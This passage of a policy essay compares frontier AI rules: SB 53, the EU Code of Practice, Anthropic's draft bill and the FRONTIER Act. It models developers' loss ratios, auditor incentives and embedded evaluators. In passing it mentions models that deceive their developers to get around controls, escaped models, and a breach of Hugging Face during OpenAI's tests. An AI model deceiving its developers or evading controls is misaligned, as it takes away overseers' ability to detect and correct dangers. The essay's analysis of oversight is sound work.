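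The legal scholar Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives xAI as an example of how little SB 53 requires, since the company complies with a framework that describes its practices in cursory terms. Bullock still thinks a light touch was right for a state law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law.

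SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Companies can be punished for lying or ignoring their own frameworks, but honestly misjudging a dangerous model is not in itself a violation.

Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if that exception applied. Because California will learn mainly about disasters, it will have trouble estimating how often developers miss smaller dangers.

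The European Union takes a somewhat stricter approach. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define and justify risk tiers and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their frameworks. Under the commitments listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they then decide whether to proceed based on whether the risks are acceptable.

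The Code also lets companies choose how much risk is acceptable. But as CSET points out, they have to choose in advance, which keeps them from relaxing the standard when they want to release a particular model. They also need independent outside evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes two exemptions from this requirement, one for a model "similarly safe" to one that already complies and one for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator.

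The Code makes the developer show that its model is acceptable, but it also lets the developer decide what counts as acceptable. One company could accept a 10% chance of danger and another only 1%, which imply very different loss ratios. The Code calls for both companies to justify their figures but doesn't specify which figure to use.

### Two proposals for blocking a model

In June 2026 Anthropic called on Congress to require independent testing and to let the government block or delay dangerous models, Quartz (2026) reported. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale defined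 in SB 53. The court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it with new findings.

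| Rule | Who has to show what | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer follows its own framework | The developer decides |
| EU Code | The developer finds the risk acceptable by criteria it set earlier | The developer should not release the model |
| Anthropic's draft | The government convinces a court before a halt | The model stays available |
| FRONTIER Act | The government makes a preliminary finding, then justifies it if challenged | The government may halt the model briefly, but can't keep it off the market |

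Anthropic's draft makes misses more likely, while the FRONTIER Act makes short false alarms more likely. Suppose a hearing takes 14 days, a dangerous model does $100 million of expected harm each day it stays available, and halting a safe model loses $5 million of benefits a day. If the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, leaving it available during the hearing loses $140 million on average, and halting it first loses $63 million. At a 3% chance, the figures are $42 million and about $68 million, so holding the hearing first is better. The average losses are equal at a chance of about 4.8%.

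The standard of proof also matters, because requiring a court to find that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous would treat a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad. But the government would have to prove a risk, not a future disaster. A judge could be 90% sure that a model poses a 2% risk of catastrophe. The outcome would then depend on whether the judge thought 2% was enough and whether the danger was close enough to be imminent. *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) defines imminent as "present or impending", which doesn't settle either question. A model that could help someone build a weapon over 18 months might not seem imminently dangerous on any given day.

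### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, and that courts can act quickly in an emergency, as they do over workplace dangers. But he agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power.

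The suspension of Fable 5 in June, which may well have been a false alarm, is good evidence for Cimino's concern. Bullock objects that, whether or not the suspension was justified, the government improvised it under authorities never designed for AI and gave Anthropic no due process.

Critics thought the draft went much too far the other way. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't direct the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge who has just found an imminent catastrophic risk would presumably consider that harm anyway, but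 the draft explicitly mentions only the harm from a false alarm.

Mowshowitz wants the government to halt a model first and argue afterward, because some AI disasters can't be undone. He adds that even under workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. He accepts that officials could abuse the power, but he still thinks a formal procedure with a quick challenge in court would be much better than what happened to Fable 5.

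The draft may not protect developers well against false alarms. Stanciuc says it would bar other agencies from suspending a model, but Cimino says it doesn't replace export controls, which the government used in June. Under the FRONTIER Act, the emergency procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer worried about another improvised halt might therefore be better off under the FRONTIER Act, even though it gives the government more power.

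Hashim considers Anthropic's draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. But the draft would stop states from suspending models on catastrophic-risk grounds, so Calvin thinks it could make a halt harder to obtain than it is now. Cimino has promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for harm, which Anthropic had copied from California.

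### Who bears each error

Both bills are mainly about who can stop a model. Developers will still make most decisions without a court or official being involved, so it matters which losses they have to bear themselves.

| | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Damages and lost business, up to everything it owns | Lost sales and staff time, partly offset by publicity or internal use |
| Users | Stolen data, or sudden loss of a model they rely on | A weaker or later model, and blocked requests |
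| Rivals | Stricter rules and suspicion of the whole industry | Often a gain, because customers switch to them |
| Outsiders, such as Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests | Break-ins, cleanup work and losses that nobody repays | Urgent work in response to a mistaken warning |
| The public | Deaths, and damage beyond what the developer can pay | Later cures and other benefits, and perhaps less trust in the next warning |

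The developer bears a large share of the losses from a false alarm but often a very small share of those from a catastrophe. It also earns revenue from a dangerous model until someone discovers the danger.

### A developer's loss ratio and society's

The economist Steven Shavell analyzed one reason for this gap in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm can't pay damages beyond its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent harm that would cost more than it owns. It also has too little reason to buy insurance against losses it would never have to pay.

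Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The developer is worth $20 billion, and there is a 50% chance that courts would hold it responsible and take all of it. The developer therefore expects to lose $10 billion if the catastrophe happens, or $1 billion for each dangerous model it releases. A false alarm costs the developer $40 million in profit and its users $60 million in benefits.

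| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from a miss | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Loss from a false alarm | $100 million | $40 million |
| Loss ratio | 100 | 25 |
| Highest acceptable chance of danger | 1.0% | 3.8% |

After the clean result in the first worked example, the model has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. Society's expected loss is $120 million if the model is released and about $99 million if it is restricted, so restriction is better for society. The developer's own expected loss is about $12 million if it releases the model and about $40 million if it restricts it, so it releases the model. The developer may be honest and may have read the evidence correctly.

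The gap between society's limit and the developer's widens as the possible catastrophe gets bigger. If the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, society's loss ratio rises to 1,000 and its limit falls to 0.1%. The developer still has only $20 billion to lose, so its limit stays at 3.8%.

A developer's ratio can be lower or higher than society's. In this example, the developer bears a tenth of the loss from a miss and four-tenths of the loss from a false alarm, so its ratio is a quarter of society's. But if it could recover most of its lost profit by using the withheld model for its own research, a false alarm might cost it only $5 million. Its ratio would then be 200, higher than society's, and it would withhold some models that society would be better off having. For models that companies mainly intend to sell, a lower ratio than society's seems much more likely.

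### Reputation, penalties and staff

A developer that causes a disaster could lose its customers even if it wins in court. But damages and lost business come out of the same $20 billion. If the developer were certain to lose everything after a catastrophe, its loss ratio would rise from 25 to 50 and its limit would fall to about 2%, still above society's. Concern for reputation may do more to prevent smaller misses, where the harm to reputation can exceed the damages. The same concern can also discourage disclosure, since a company that searches thoroughly for its own mistakes, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face breach, gives critics more mistakes to count.

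Fines work differently because the government can collect them before any catastrophe. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which would do little to deter a company that would lose $40 million by following its framework. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, so if the government discovered a violation that had lasted 60 days, it could fine the company up to $60 million, more than the company would lose by complying.

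Employees can push their company toward caution by objecting, resigning or reporting dangers to the authorities. They and their families would also be among the victims of a global catastrophe, and the company's assets would not limit that loss. Mills reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI already doubt that the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. But employees may also own shares, and the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic worked against caution.

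Compulsory insurance could remove the limit Shavell identified. If an insurer covered the whole $100 billion and based its premiums on each model's actual danger, the developer's ratio in the example would rise to 125, slightly above society's, because the developer would still ignore its users' losses from a false alarm. But the insurer would need to be able to pay $100 billion and to estimate a risk that the developer can't measure well.

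### The opposite bias in drug regulation

Drug regulators have different incentives. They earn nothing when a company sells a drug, and they can expect more blame for approving a harmful one than for delaying a good one. Patients who suffer side effects can often identify the cause, but people who die waiting seldom know that an unapproved drug would have saved them. Patients sometimes organize against delay, as when AIDS activists protested at the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration in 1988.

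In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how strict drug trials should be to minimize total expected harm. Trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass, which is equivalent to missing a dangerous AI model. Using data on the death and disability each disease causes, they found that the best figure for pancreatic cancer was 23.9% to 27.8%, because patients with a deadly disease and few treatments lose a great deal when a good drug fails its trial. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best figure was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the convention.

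Government officials who licensed AI models might restrict too many, because they would be blamed for disasters but not for forgone benefits. The calculation also suggests that one standard of evidence for all dangers would be too strict for some and too lax for others. For example, a filter on biology questions and a ban on a general-purpose model shouldn't need the same amount of proof.

This calculation would be much harder for AI. Isakov and colleagues had statistics on how many people each disease kills, while nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Also, most of the harm from a bad drug falls on patients who hoped to benefit from it, whereas someone killed by a weapon that a model helped to make may have had nothing to gain from the model.

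### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner's argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) implies that deciding whether a model has reached a trigger requires a value judgment, although developers often present the question as purely technical. Rudner argued that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

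Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could avoid the value judgment by stating a probability and letting others decide what to do. An AI evaluator could likewise report a 3% chance of danger and let a legislature decide how to weigh missed dangers against false alarms. Rudner had anticipated this answer. To report 3%, the evaluator must first accept that figure as correct, which requires deciding how much checking is enough.

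Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) to choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumors. Counting the borderline cases as tumors makes a false alarm more likely and a miss less likely. Readers of the final figure can't see which choice the pathologist made.

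AI tests involve similar choices. One that came up in the outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1 is how many resources to give the model compared with the people it is tested against. A probability based on such a test would depend on that choice without revealing it. Jeffrey's proposal is still better than announcing that a model is "safe", because it separates at least part of the evidence from the decision. But a developer that reports a probability should also explain how it handled borderline results and whether other reasonable choices would have changed the figure.

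### Common triggers

If developers' own loss ratios are too low, one remedy is to set a minimum trigger for every company. Anterola and colleagues propose this, along with a shared way of measuring whether a model has reached it. Companies could still set stricter triggers. A shared minimum would make it harder for a company to gain an advantage with a weaker or vaguer one.

Existing policies differ too much for this to be simple. OpenAI's High trigger for cyberattacks covers roughly the same harm as Google DeepMind's only cyber trigger, but neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no trigger for cyberattacks. Two months later, the company withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. This was one of the most burdensome restrictions any developer has imposed, and no formal trigger prompted it.

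Anterola and colleagues think a common minimum is already feasible for automated AI research, where it would depend on how fast AI improves. They can calculate one for cyberattacks, but many of the inputs are their own illustrative estimates. They can't calculate one for biological weapons, so common triggers are least ready for one of the dangers that developers worry about most.

Who sets the minimum also matters. If companies negotiate it among themselves, it will probably reflect their own loss ratios. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to society's loss ratio because it defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition includes benefits to users and harm to outsiders, regardless of what the developer would gain or lose. However, if a uniform trigger were too lax, every developer could miss the same danger.

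### Auditors and the companies that pay them

Someone outside the company also has to check whether a model has reached a trigger. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed organization to judge whether their safety practices are adequate. Somewhat smaller developers would only need an auditor to confirm that they follow their own frameworks. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likens the two reviews to grading an essay's arguments and checking that the student answered the question. A compliance audit would not change a developer's low loss ratio, because the auditor would accept whatever triggers the framework contains.

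Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their own evaluators. Anthropic's draft would forbid payments that depend on the result, but it would let evaluators certify themselves. Bullock expects that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome checks. King is more optimistic about competition under the FRONTIER Act, because the government could revoke a careless organization's license and because he thinks developers will avoid organizations with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But an auditor may be slow because it is thorough, and developers have little reason to reward thoroughness.

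In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance, which differ in how much auditors must rely on the company's word. In January they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Brundage and colleagues also found that developers can substantially influence when assessments happen, what they cover and what gets published. They recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a search for other ways to pay for audits.

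### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given some outside evaluators much closer access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

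Evaluators inside a company can notice things that a short review would miss, such as a warning that staff explained away. Redactions could still make their reports less useful, particularly if they removed details that readers need to judge a test's catch rate. A delay could also matter a great deal if the evaluators were concerned about a model the company was about to release.

Limits on scope may be a bigger problem than redactions, because even an unredacted report won't cover what the evaluators weren't allowed to investigate. The earlier outside reviews of gpt-oss and of the Hugging Face breach both left out important decisions by OpenAI.

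Anthropic compared its METR evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners represent government agencies that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can only report what it finds. Publicity should still make a developer somewhat more careful. If it raised the chance of being held responsible for a catastrophe from 50% to 80% in the earlier example, the developer's loss ratio would rise from 25 to 40. The highest chance of danger it would accept would then fall from 3.8% to 2.4%, still above society's limit of 1%.
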